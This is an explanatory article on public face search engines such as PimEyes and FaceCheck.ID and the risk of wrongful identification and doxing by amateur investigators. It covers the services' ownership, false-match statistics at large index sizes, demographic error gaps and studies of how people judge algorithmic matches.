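# Public face search tools and the harms of amateur online investigations

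## What is a face search engine, and how do amateur investigators use one?

A face search engine is a website or app that takes a photo of a face and returns online pictures of faces that its software rates as similar, usually with links to the pages where they appear. Police forces have run face recognition on their own databases for years, but now anyone with a bank card can run a similar search on a stranger. PimEyes, the best-known service, costs users in Germany €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. Hobbyists, activists, reporters and angry crowds use PimEyes and its competitors to identify people in viral photos and videos.

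Reverse image search, an older and more familiar tool, looks for copies or near-copies of a picture, such as the same photo resized, cropped or reposted on another site. It need not compare faces. If a scammer has stolen a model's portrait for a dating profile, a reverse image search may well find the original, but it is not much use for finding *other* photos of the model. Face search is designed to find those. A Washington Post report from May 2021, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a 40-year-old man in Germany who uploaded a snapshot, taken 17 years earlier, of himself drinking beer on a train. PimEyes returned a link to a recent YouTube video of him. The two images had only his face in common, and it was older and at a different angle in the video.

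(The companies blur the distinction themselves. PimEyes and its rival FaceCheck.ID both advertise "reverse image search", so someone who reports having "reverse-searched" a photo may mean either thing.)

### From a photo to a list of links

Before anyone uploads a photo to search, PimEyes sends automated programs across the web to look for photos that contain faces. It adds each face they find to an index, which users later search (research papers call it the gallery). In The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022), PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, compared the index to a library's card catalog. He said the company keeps the web address of each image and a code for the facial features in it, but not the photo. A search checks only the index, not the live web, so it cannot find a person whose photos these programs never reached.

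The photo that a user submits is called the probe. The software first detects the face, which means finding it in the photo and cropping it out. A neural network then turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In modern systems, most of these numbers have no plain meaning. Journalists usually describe them as measurements, such as the distance between the eyes and the nose, which is a reasonable simplification. FaceNet, a widely copied system that Google researchers published in 2015, gives each face 128 numbers. Training adjusts the network until two photos of the same person produce lists that are closer together than those from photos of different people. PimEyes has disclosed little about its algorithms except that it built them in-house, so it is unclear how closely they resemble FaceNet.

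The software compares two faces by calculating the distance between their lists of numbers. For example, if each list had only two numbers and the probe were (0.2, 0.9), an indexed face at (0.3, 0.8) would be about 0.14 away, and another at (0.9, 0.1) would be about 1.06 away. The software makes this sort of comparison across the index and converts each distance into a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. It reports a match when the score is above a threshold. The user then gets a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches with links to their source pages, and has to judge them.

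FaceCheck.ID shows its scores to users. On its home page, *Reverse Image Search*, the company labels 90 to 100 a "Certain Match", 83 to 89 "Confident", 70 to 82 "Uncertain" and 50 to 69 "Weak". These labels describe ranges of similarity, so a score of 90 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the two photos show the same person. A user could easily read it that way, especially given the word "certain". The company also warns on the page that many unrelated people look alike.

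A false match occurs when the software reports a match between photos of two different people. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a false match. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but causes the software to miss more genuine photos of the person. The next section explains why even a tiny rate causes trouble in a very large index.

A face search engine usually doesn't give the user a name. Bellingcat's *FaceCheck.ID* explains that FaceCheck.ID supplies no full name or email address, so the user has to work out from the linked pages whom they show. (Bellingcat is an investigative group that works from public sources and maintains a guide to such tools.) PimEyes' founders rested their legal defense on this point, arguing that a service that attaches no names to faces identifies nobody. The distinction makes little difference in practice,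 because many of the linked pages are news stories, staff directories or club photos with captions, where the user can find the name by opening the link.

### PimEyes and its owners, 2017 to 2026

FindFace, a public face search app that the Russian company NtechLab released in 2016, came before PimEyes. People used it to expose sex workers and protesters, and two years later NtechLab announced that it would withdraw its algorithm from public access. NtechLab sold the algorithm to the Moscow city government, among others, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*.

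PimEyes launched in 2017 as the hobby project of two graduates of the Wrocław University of Science and Technology in Poland, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina. The company reported 100 million faces in 2018, 500 million a year later and 900 million by April 2020, according to *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, Laufer and Meineck's 2020 investigation for netzpolitik.org. Laufer and Meineck also found that the founders had run a sister site, Catfished, which invited people to "find out more about your crush". PimEyes added sentences about protecting your privacy to its home page only after the journalists sent it questions.

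One test of the face search engine PimEyes used stills of 94 members of the German parliament, taken from its television channel, with the heads shrunk to the size of stamps. Running all the stills through PimEyes took under five minutes, and it found further photos of 93 of the members. Politicians are among the most photographed people, so the test is weaker evidence of how well PimEyes can find an ordinary person with a handful of pictures online.

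Later in 2020 the brand passed to Face Recognition Solutions Ltd., a company registered at a single room in the Seychelles, whose new owner wished to stay anonymous. Gobronidze, a Georgian security scholar who had met the founders while lecturing in Poland in 2017, bought PimEyes in December 2021 through a company he registered in Dubai. He has not disclosed the price. In the interview *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, he told netzpolitik.org that the sellers were "some team in Belize", and the index then held at most about 2.1 billion faces. According to Koever, PimEyes still belonged to a Georgian businessman in October 2026. It now advertises more than 10 billion images, but this is a count of pictures, not people, so it doesn't show that the number of faces grew fivefold.

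Regulators have been slower to act. Hamburg's data protection authority received a complaint about PimEyes in July 2020 and closed the case more than five years later. On April 30, 2026, the Austrian privacy organization noyb sued the authority for closing it, with support from the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, which announced this in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026). PimEyes still operates, although an EU ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping has applied since February 2025.

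Two developments from September 2026 suggest where the technology may go next. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, was testing a tool that uses a match to find possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. IBTimes UK's *New Meta Glasses Pitch an 'Enhanced Privacy Platform'* (2026) reported that dormant face recognition code connected with Meta's smart glasses had already reached millions of phones.

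### The services in late 2026

What an index contains matters as much as its size. The New York Times searched for a dozen of its journalists, with their consent, and got pictures from news articles, wedding photographers' pages, review sites, blogs and pornography sites. PimEyes says it leaves out social media. That was not true in 2020, when Laufer and Meineck took screenshots of results from Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. By 2022, netzpolitik.org reported that such results were gone. FaceCheck.ID does search social media, along with mugshots, sex offender sites and pages about scammers, so when it returns the wrong person, the picture may be a police photo.

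Non-paying users of PimEyes can see the matching faces but not the sites they come from, as Bellingcat's *PimEyes* describes. The subscription is what buys the links. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* also offers a plan with unlimited daily searches, which cost about €370 a month in 2022. FaceCheck.ID sells credits. Tools for Humans' *FaceCheck.ID Review* puts the smallest package at around $6 for 36 credits, and a search uses three, so a single look at a stranger comes to about 50 cents. (Bellingcat found that the company took only cryptocurrency; Tools for Humans lists PayPal too.)

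There are many newer services, and they are hard to tell apart. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* advertises the same six categories as FaceCheck.ID, from social media to mugshots. According to Mazi's *Face Search* (2026), a service with nearly the same name sells one-off credits and shows a free preview of whether any match is likely. A third, face2social, sells direct links to social media profiles. It ranked first in IBTimes UK's *Best Face Search Engines for Social Media in 2026* (2026), but that comparison covered 18 people and reads like an advertisement, so the ranking is very weak evidence.

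Some of these products have no index of their own. The App Store listing for the phone app *Facial Recognition* discloses that it runs on FaceCheck.ID but denies any association with the company. An amateur who checks a match on a second service and gets the same face back may therefore have searched the same index twice.

It is also not always clear who runs face search engines. Silverman (2025) found in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* that some of the nine would not say who owned them and that one operated from Iran. Users give these companies photos of other people, and the photos can leak. In August 2026, Arntz (2026) reported in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that a researcher had found an open database belonging to the people-finder ClarityCheck.

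| Service | What it searches | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | News, blogs, photographers' pages, review and pornography sites; no social media, by the company's account | €32.90 a month in Germany for up to 75 searches a day | Koever; The New York Times |
| FaceCheck.ID | Social media, news, blogs, videos, mugshots, sex offender and scammer pages | About 50 cents a search in the smallest package, about 18 cents in the largest | FaceCheck.ID; Tools for Humans |
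| FaceSearch | The same categories, by its own account | Two free searches, then $5 a week to $50 a month | FaceSearch |
| FindClone | The Russian social network VKontakte | $5 a month in 2022 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Google Images | Copies of a picture and similar pictures, without a biometric face search | Free | Laufer and Meineck |

Laufer and Meineck wrote that Google could build a biometric search without much technical difficulty, but that privacy law stands in the way. The image search of the Russian company Yandex is a less clear case. In 2019, activists in Moscow published the names of police officers photographed beating demonstrators, and the head of a research group suggested that the activists had used FindClone together with Yandex.

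### How an amateur investigation runs

An amateur investigation usually starts with an image that makes people angry or curious, such as a still from a video of an assault or a face in a crowd. Someone crops the face and runs a search. If the face is blurred or half hidden, they may first ask an image generator to fill in the rest, then search for the AI-reconstructed face instead. The search engine returns a list of candidates. The searcher picks a picture that looks right and finds a name on the page it came from, and then someone posts the name.

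After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, a loose collective of volunteers who called themselves "sedition hunters" worked through the footage in this way. A photo researcher in London spent hours on PimEyes trying to identify members of the mob. He told the Washington Post that one of his first searches had led to a suspect's decade-old mugshot.

Identifying someone this way depends on three separate claims, though it can take minutes and feel like a single discovery. The first is that the face in the search result belongs to the person in the viral image. The second is that the name on the page belongs to that face, which may be false because captions can be wrong and scammers use strangers' portraits. The third is that the person in the image did what the crowd believes they did. The similarity score bears only on the first claim, and even there it is only a lead. Bellingcat's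 guide says that a face match is never sufficient without other evidence.

If any of these claims is false, the result can be a wrongful identification, which means publicly naming someone as the person in an image, or as the culprit, when they are not. Even if the claims are all true, the post may be doxing, or publishing a person's name or private details without consent in a way that exposes them to harassment.

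The people who do this have little in common. Some are trained in open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means investigation from public material. Some of these researchers check their findings in private before publishing. Others, such as the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess, post provisional findings live on social media and correct them as they go, which van Ess defends as a way of teaching the method and inviting criticism. Other users are activists, like the Moscow group that named the police officers. Some have a private grievance, like the tech executive who told The New York Times that he regularly used PimEyes to unmask accounts that harassed him. On anonymous forums such as 4chan and its Russian counterpart Dvach, subscribers offer to run searches for anyone who posts a photo, usually of a woman. AlgorithmWatch quotes one Dvach user who didn't want to waste his 40 remaining searches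 before his subscription lapsed.

Police face searches differ from amateur ones in the size of the index and the legal authority they require. The German police's face recognition system searched a database of about 3.65 million people in 2020. Two years later, PimEyes' owner put its index at up to 2.1 billion faces, nearly 600 times as many. In April 2026, the German cabinet was still proposing amendments to give federal police legal grounds to run face searches on publicly accessible online images, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. Any subscriber to a face search engine in the country could already run one. Police software also makes errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an arrest that followed a search on a grainy photo of a hooded,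 partly hidden face, with no corroborating evidence.

The police also have to act on a match before it hurts anyone, such as by opening a file or persuading a judge, and a suspect can later challenge it in court. These checks sometimes fail. An amateur cannot arrest anyone but can publish a name without anyone's approval, and the person named may first learn of the accusation from a hostile message.

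## Why does a search of billions of faces return convincing strangers?

A face search engine in effect compares the probe with every face in its index, so even a very rare error has many chances to occur. If the index holds *N* faces and the false match rate is *f*, a search returns *N* × *f* false matches on average. With a billion faces and a false match rate of one in a million, that is 1,000 strangers per search.

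A good face recognition algorithm can realistically keep its false match rate to one in a million comparisons of different people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern software can run below that rate and still miss fewer than 1% of genuine matches, at least on photos of the quality that governments collect. Apple claims about the same rate for Face ID, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public benchmark of this software. That rate is excellent for a phone, which only compares whoever picks it up with its owner, but in a search of a billion faces it would produce about a thousand false matches.

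A 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gives a rough estimate of *f* for one product, Amazon's Rekognition. The ACLU used the software, at its default threshold of 80%, to search for all 535 members of Congress among 25,000 arrest photos, and 28 of the members matched somebody. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, calls the test misleading in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021, updated July 2026), partly because the ACLU did not say whether the database held any real photos of the members. But a database without them is the right one for counting false matches, because every match is then an error. The result is about two false matches per million comparisons, or about 2,000 in a search of a billion faces.

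Amazon later ran a similar test on 850,000 images with a threshold of 99%, the setting it recommends to police, and got no false matches. But the test involved only about 455 million comparisons, so the true rate of false matches could still be one in 150 million. At that rate, a search of a billion faces would return six or seven strangers.

### How far to trust a match

Suppose that amateurs run 1,000 searches, each for a different person. Let *p* be the chance that the person is in the index, and *h* the chance that the software finds them if they are. With *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.9, 300 of the 1,000 people are in the index and the software finds 270 of them. If each search also returns one stranger on average, the users see 1,270 people, of whom 270, or 21%, are the right ones. In general, the share of returned people who are the right one is

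*ph* / (*ph* + *Nf*).

| Average false matches per search (*Nf*) | Right people returned in 1,000 searches | Strangers returned | Share who are the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 270 | 100 | 73% |
| 1 | 270 | 1,000 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 270 | 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

With one false match per search, half of the people returned would be strangers, even if the index included everyone on Earth and the software never missed anybody.

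The formula assumes one image per person and one fixed threshold, but neither assumption holds for real services. Someone with 20 photos online gives the software 20 chances to find them, which raises *h*. But a stranger with 20 photos also has 20 chances to match, and if one photo passes the threshold, others probably will too. A user who sees five pictures of the same stranger may treat them as five separate confirmations, although they are closer to a single coincidence.

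Ranking the results helps, because a genuine photo usually scores higher than a stranger's. If the right person always comes first when the software finds them, the top result is right in 27% of the searches above, even with a thousand strangers further down the list. The 0.03% is therefore too low for a user who looks only at the top result, but that result is still a stranger in the other 73% of searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) distinguishes automated uses, which need a high threshold, from investigations, where the software can return the most similar faces for a person to review. Without a threshold, every search returns faces, and if the person isn't in the index, the top result is the stranger the software rates most similar.

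The similarity scores are little help, because each developer picks its own scale, as NIST notes. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72 and another scored it 0.4118, but both scores were strong matches that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. So users can learn very little from the "Certain Match" label that FaceCheck.ID attaches to a score of 90 unless the company also publishes how often photos of two different people score 90.

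The best evidence on how small *f* can get comes from mugshots. The Federation of American Scientists cites a NIST test in which the best algorithm searched 1.6 million of them. At a threshold where 0.3% of searches for absent people returned somebody, it missed only 0.05% of the people who were present. Dividing 0.3% by 1.6 million gives a false match rate of about two in a billion, some 500 times lower than in the opening example. At that rate, a search of the 2.1 billion faces PimEyes held in 2022 would still return about four false matches, and with the same *p* and *h* only about 6% of the people returned would be the right one. This is a rough extrapolation, since PimEyes' index is over a thousand times larger than the one NIST searched and web photos are much messier than mugshots.

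To do as well as the top row of the table, a search of a billion faces would need a false match rate of one in ten billion. Even checking whether an algorithm achieves this is hard. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NIST estimates false match rates from over a billion pairs of photos. An algorithm that good and one several times worse would both most likely make no false matches in a test of that size.

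### Larger indexes contain closer look-alikes

The closest lookalike in a large index of faces is almost certainly more convincing than the closest in a small one, just as the tallest person in a full stadium is almost certainly taller than the tallest person in a classroom. Adding faces gives the software more strangers to choose from but doesn't change the genuine photo's score.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports how similarity scores for strangers changed with the number of photos searched. For an experiment on mock witnesses, which the next section describes, the researchers searched for eight men in sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police booking photos, leaving out each man's own pictures. The best-scoring stranger's similarity score averaged 0.181 in the smallest set, 0.249 in the middle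 one and 0.406 in the largest, on a scale where identical embeddings would score 1. With so few men, the difference between the two smaller sets was not statistically significant. The largest set also came from a later release of the photo collection, so differences in the photos themselves may explain some of the increase.

The earlier studies that Argueta and colleagues review support the same conclusion, though. Pangelinan and colleagues found that as more people join an index, strangers' scores rise while the scores of genuine matches hardly change. Vareto and colleagues tested indexes of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the index size, so each doubling lowered that share by about the same amount. If the trend continues to the databases that police search, Argueta and colleagues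 write, the top stranger may "effectively be guaranteed to be a doppelganger". PimEyes' index is more than 30,000 times larger than the largest that Vareto and colleagues tested, so accuracy may not fall at the same rate up to that size, but it almost certainly still falls.

Look-alikes can turn up even among a few thousand people. Edakoth and colleagues ran four commercial algorithms on photos of 2,087 volunteers, excluding comparisons between twins. With every algorithm, at least three pairs of strangers passed a threshold of one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Such close resemblances are possible in a group this small because 2,000 people form about two million pairs.

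Better software counteracts the effect of a growing index. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NIST has found that face recognition errors have halved about every two years over the decades. PimEyes reported that its index grew ninefold between 2018 and 2020. If its false match rate halved over the same period, a search in 2020 would have returned four or five times as many strangers as one in 2018, unless the company also raised its match threshold.

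### Blur, angle and age

Face recognition used to fail on the kind of images that amateurs care about. In 2013, after online crowds had named innocent people as suspects in the Boston Marathon bombing, Joshua Klontz and Anil Jain of Michigan State University tested whether software could have identified the two real suspects, who were brothers. In *A Case Study on Unconstrained Facial Recognition Using the Boston Marathon Bombings Suspects*, they added known photos of the brothers to an index of one million mugshots and searched it. One commercial system ranked a photo of the younger brother first. This result was an exception, and the software still performed poorly on faces that were angled, low-resolution or partly covered.

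The best algorithms have since become very good at this. Both of the 2014 algorithms that Grother tried failed on the same two photos of Lennon. In a 2026 demonstration, Grother put a portrait from 2004 into an index with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with high scores, for search photos that included a face in shadow, a head turned 90 degrees from the camera and a driver's license photo from 2021. A few search photos still failed, including one for which only a single algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15. The demonstration used one person's face, so it shows what the technology can do but not how often it succeeds.

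Face recognition has continued to improve since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest one-to-many mugshot tests, including one with 12 million people. It said its error rate in searches of border photos was over 40% lower than that of its 2025 entry, but the announcement gives no actual error rates.

According to Grother, a search should succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the index, the indexed photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. An amateur with a still from a security camera can rarely confirm more than one or two of these conditions. Even a mild departure from them matters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about one genuine match in 30, roughly 18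 times its usual miss rate, when the search photo came from a kiosk camera and the index held visa photos.

Poor images also cause false matches. Grother shows that faces of 32 by 24 pixels can score as highly similar to strangers' faces, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. One plausible reason is that degraded images share the same flaws, and a network trained on clear photos can extract little else from them. A threshold that gives one false match in a million on passport photos may therefore give many more on video stills, leaving the user with more strangers to rule out.

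Grother lists long-term ageing and children's faces among the remaining sources of error, and Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Relatives are a harder problem. In searches of 12 million mugshots, Grother found that some pairs filed as different people scored as high as genuine matches. Some of these pairs were one person filed under two identities, but others were twins or siblings. About 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins, and no match-score threshold reliably separates one twin from the other.

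### Some groups get more false matches

A service usually applies one threshold to everybody, but the number of strangers who pass it depends on whom the user is looking for. NIST tests this with an index of about 728,000 border photos of 350,000 people. In the examples it highlights, searches for women who were not in the index returned somebody about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women as for Eastern European women.

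NIST cautions against applying these ratios to other indexes because the groups in this one differ greatly in size. But group size explains only a little of the gap. The index held 94,115 East Asian women, about 3.4 times the 27,994 Eastern European women, and only 10,675 West African women. If most false matches come from a person's own group, West African women had fewer potential look-alikes than Eastern European women and still got far more false matches. The ratio between these two groups would then be closer to 50 than 19 per comparison.

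False matches tend to come from a person's own demographic group. Grother charts the rates for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. Two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A Polish man and a Ghanaian man matched about once in a million comparisons or less, the lowest rate on the chart. This largely explains why the strangers are so convincing. They are usually of the same sex and ethnic background as the person in the probe photo, and often of about the same age, so the quick checks a user might make won't expose them.

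Comparisons of single pairs show similar gaps across the best software. The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best algorithms in NIST's tests, the false match rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The chief scientist of one leading company said the racial gap is only about 1.5-fold in practice. Mislabeled visa photos could account for some of the difference, because two photos of one applicant under different names would be counted as a false match.

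The Security Industry Association emphasizes this last point and blames visa fraud in Somali data for much of the gap that NIST reported in 2019. But NIST has since dropped the Somali photos, and the disparities remain. Biometric Update described them as "persistent" in its coverage of NIST's one-to-one report of September 1, 2026. The association's better evidence comes from US mugshots, where the 100 best algorithms find over 99.5% of genuine matches for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, though the rate is usually slightly lower for white men than for the other groups. But that comparison holds the false match rate equal for all four groups, which may require a different threshold for each. NIST points out that a working system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the probe photo. The mugshot results are good evidence that the software misses few people in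 any group, but they don't show that people in every group are equally unlikely to be mistaken for a stranger when the system uses one threshold.

### What could "99.5% Search Accuracy" mean?

PimEyes advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy" at the top of its home page and "98% search accuracy" further down, with no definition beside either number. Either could be based on any of several error rates, which have very different consequences.

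The 99.5% figure most likely means that PimEyes finds a person in 99.5% of searches when they are in the index, which would make it a value for *h*. The industry often uses "accuracy" in this sense. For example, the Security Industry Association says that the top 100 developers can match a photo in a database of 12 million between 99.74% and 99.94% of the time. In one place on the same page, the association labels 0.0001% a "false negative error rate", but its technical note makes clear that this is the false match rate. Even a very high *h* does little to make a match more trustworthy. With one false match per search and *p* = 0.3, raising *h* from 0.9 to 0.995 increases the share of matches that show the right person from 21% to 23%.

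If the software instead judged 99.5% of pairs of faces correctly, it would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 200. A search of a billion faces would then return five million strangers, so many that people wouldn't pay for the service.

A much more impressive possibility is that 99.5% of searches for people outside the index correctly return nobody. With the *p* and *h* used above, a match would then be correct about 98% of the time. But across a billion faces, this would require a false match rate of around five in a trillion, several hundred times lower than the rate implied by the best mugshot result. PimEyes would need to publish strong evidence for that rate.

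The share of results that show the right person depends on who is searching for whom, even if it averages the 99.5% that users would probably assume. PimEyes tells customers to look for themselves, and many of them will know that they have pictures online, so *p* is high. An amateur trying to name a passerby in a video may be looking for someone with no indexed photo. With the same software and threshold, 0.1 false matches per search and *h* = 0.9, the share of right people is 89% when *p* is 0.9, but only 21% when *p* is 0.03.

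Journalists' tests don't settle the question either. The search for German members of parliament, for example, measured only *h*. Measuring false matches means searching for people known to be absent from the index and counting how many searches return somebody. NIST does this with databases it controls, but an outsider can't easily do it with PimEyes, because only the company can look up who is in the index. The Federation of American Scientists notes that participation in NIST's testing is voluntary. PimEyes could submit its algorithm, but NIST would test it on NIST's photos, and the company would still have to provide the rate for its own index and threshold.

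## Can people tell a false match from a true one?

The usual safeguard against false matches is to have a person compare the two photos before anyone acts on the result. In the largest recent test, untrained people rejected about four in five of the hardest false matches, but they also failed to recognize a third of the genuine ones. They also had much better photos than most amateur investigators have.

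### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

Matching photos of a stranger is harder than recognizing a friend. Checking a match probably seems simple because people recognize friends easily, even in blurry photos. The usual explanation is that we have seen a friend's face in hundreds of different conditions and know how it varies, whereas we may have only one picture of a stranger. If a second picture looks a bit different, we can't tell whether it shows someone else or the same person ten years older, with a new haircut or photographed through a different lens.

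The average person misjudges 20% to 30% of pairs in standard tests with unfamiliar faces, even in good laboratory conditions (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). Hair often distracts people. In the mock-witness experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants sometimes rejected genuine photos of a man because he had braids in one picture and a buzz cut in another.

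Matching faces for a living doesn't seem to help much. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared people standing in front of them with photo ID cards and accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a second test. Some officers were very accurate, but they weren't the ones with the most experience.

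An algorithm's false matches should be harder still to spot, because the software selects the strangers whose faces it rates most similar to the probe photo. How much harder depends on whether people and software rely on the same features. If the software tended to confuse faces that look quite different to us, people could rule out almost all of its errors at a glance.

### How 801 people judged the software's mistakes

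Edakoth and colleagues tested this using four commercial algorithms and 801 volunteers with no training in the task. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of clear, frontal photos, all selected using one of the algorithms. Nine pairs showed strangers whom the algorithm would wrongly match at some threshold, and three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

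The false matches came in three levels of difficulty. The easiest would pass a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons but fail a threshold of one in 10,000. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of these as the same person. The hardest would pass at one in 100,000 but fail at one in a million, and volunteers accepted 21% of them. Volunteers recognized only 67% of the true pairs.

In the earlier example, 1,000 searches return 270 right people and 1,000 strangers. Reviewers who accept 67% of the right people and 21% of the strangers would keep 181 right people and 210 strangers. This would raise the share of matches that show the right person from 21% to 46%, so a checked match would still be wrong slightly more often than not. If the strangers were as easy to reject as those in the lowest band, the share would be 68%.

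These figures may be too pessimistic, because the researchers picked the most similar strangers in each band and the least similar true pairs that still passed the strictest threshold. People would probably do better on a random sample of the software's matches. But most of the other differences between the study and a real search make an amateur's job harder. The photos had no blur or odd angles, and the volunteers saw neither a candidate list nor the software's score. The software had also searched only about 2,000 people for look-alikes. Seeing nine false pairs to three true ones may have inclined the volunteers to answer "different", whereas someone who has just paid for a search and found a promising face is probably inclined to answer "same".

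How often volunteers accepted false matches also depended on the software. All four algorithms were about equally accurate, but the published figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of them, the lowest rate, and about 29% from another, the highest. An accuracy benchmark therefore doesn't measure how convincing a service's errors look to its users.

A stricter threshold leaves false matches that are harder to spot, but that isn't a good reason to use a loose one. Moving from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 100,000 removes 99% of false matches, which far outweighs the reviewers' lower success at catching the rest.

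### Choosing from a candidate list

Users of face search engines usually look through a list for the right face, which may not be there, rather than judging one pair at a time. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with the software that Australian passport staff used and a database of more than a million passport photos. Each list showed eight faces below a new application photo. In half of the lists, one of the eight was an older photo of the applicant.

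Untrained participants answered correctly for 47.6% of the lists. Passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work scored 48.1%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Specialist facial examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored much higher, at 69.1%, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often.

The test was hard because the older photos of adults were taken almost ten years earlier on average, two-thirds of the applicants were children, teenagers or young adults, and participants had only 18 seconds per list. But the time limit can't explain much of the result, because students in a separate experiment with no time limit scored only 45% for adults and 39% for children. White and colleagues cite an older study in which people searched for a man among ten photos from the same day, selected by humans rather than software, and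 were wrong about 30% of the time. They attribute part of the difference to ageing and part to the software, which could search a vast database for faces that people would confuse.

Face search software has improved enormously since 2015, and its lists of possible matches are now more likely to include the right person. But the newer lists are harder for people to judge. Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms in 2024. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, the newer lists contained more strangers who could be mistaken for the person being sought, so examiners found the right person less often when he was on the list and wrongly picked somebody more often when he wasn't.

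People also make more mistakes with longer lists. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications. (In the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, the examiner had a list of 243 faces and chose the ninth.) Heyer and colleagues also found that faster judgments were more accurate, presumably because people decide quickly when the answer is obvious. But Hua and colleagues found that accuracy fell when people had less time to look, so hurrying on purpose would be a mistake.

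### From witnesses to online crowds

Argueta and colleagues tested how witnesses respond to the best look-alike from a search. Each of 104 students studied a photo of a man, then sorted eight more photos into pictures of him and pictures of others until they got it right. After a minute's break, they saw a lineup of six photos, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man. They did this for six men. In most of the lineups, the man was absent and one photo showed the stranger ranked most similar to him in an index of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five showed "fillers", whom the researchers picked from further down the similarity ranking.

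Students picked the top-ranked stranger in 8.2% of lineups with the smallest index, 8.7% with the middle one and 20.2% with the largest. They often picked fillers too, so part of this was guessing. With the smallest index, they picked the stranger only slightly more often than the average filler (6.4%). With the largest, they picked him more than twice as often as the average filler (8.5%). But the 20.2% represents only 21 lineups, built around six men, so one or two extraordinary look-alikes could account for much of the increase.

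Students who picked somebody were also more confident with the largest index than with the middle one (6.2 against 5.4 out of 10). Argueta and colleagues conclude that large indexes make people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. The ratings cover every pick, including fillers, and confidence did not differ significantly between the smallest index (5.8) and the largest.

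The selection effect also applies to online crowds, whose look-alikes come from billions of faces. Unlike a witness, though, a crowd doesn't have to rely on memory. It can put the two photos side by side, enlarge them and take as long as it likes, which should make it more accurate.

A crowd also has disadvantages, however. In a police lineup, many wrong guesses fall on fillers, and a witness who picks a filler reveals their unreliability to the police without incriminating a suspect. When a post shows only one candidate next to the probe, every wrong guess falls on that candidate. A witness also saw the culprit, so their memory is evidence that the software never had. Most people in a comment thread have only the picture that the software has already compared. If they all agree that the faces match, their agreement is some evidence of resemblance, but it adds nothing new about who was at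 the scene.

### Seeing the software's answer first

Edakoth's volunteers didn't know the software's output, but users of a face search engine nearly always do, from a score, a label or just the order of the results. People tend to defer to such output even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some pairs came with an earlier verdict of "same" or "different", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another person. These verdicts shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. They made the volunteers more or less willing to call a pair a match, but no better at telling true pairs from false ones. A verdict from a person had as much influence as one from a computer, so an early comment saying "that's definitely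 him" may bias later readers as much as a search tool's score does.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions*, found that people relied more on a face recognition algorithm's decision when masks made the faces harder to see. Masks, hoods and sunglasses are common in the footage that amateurs investigate.

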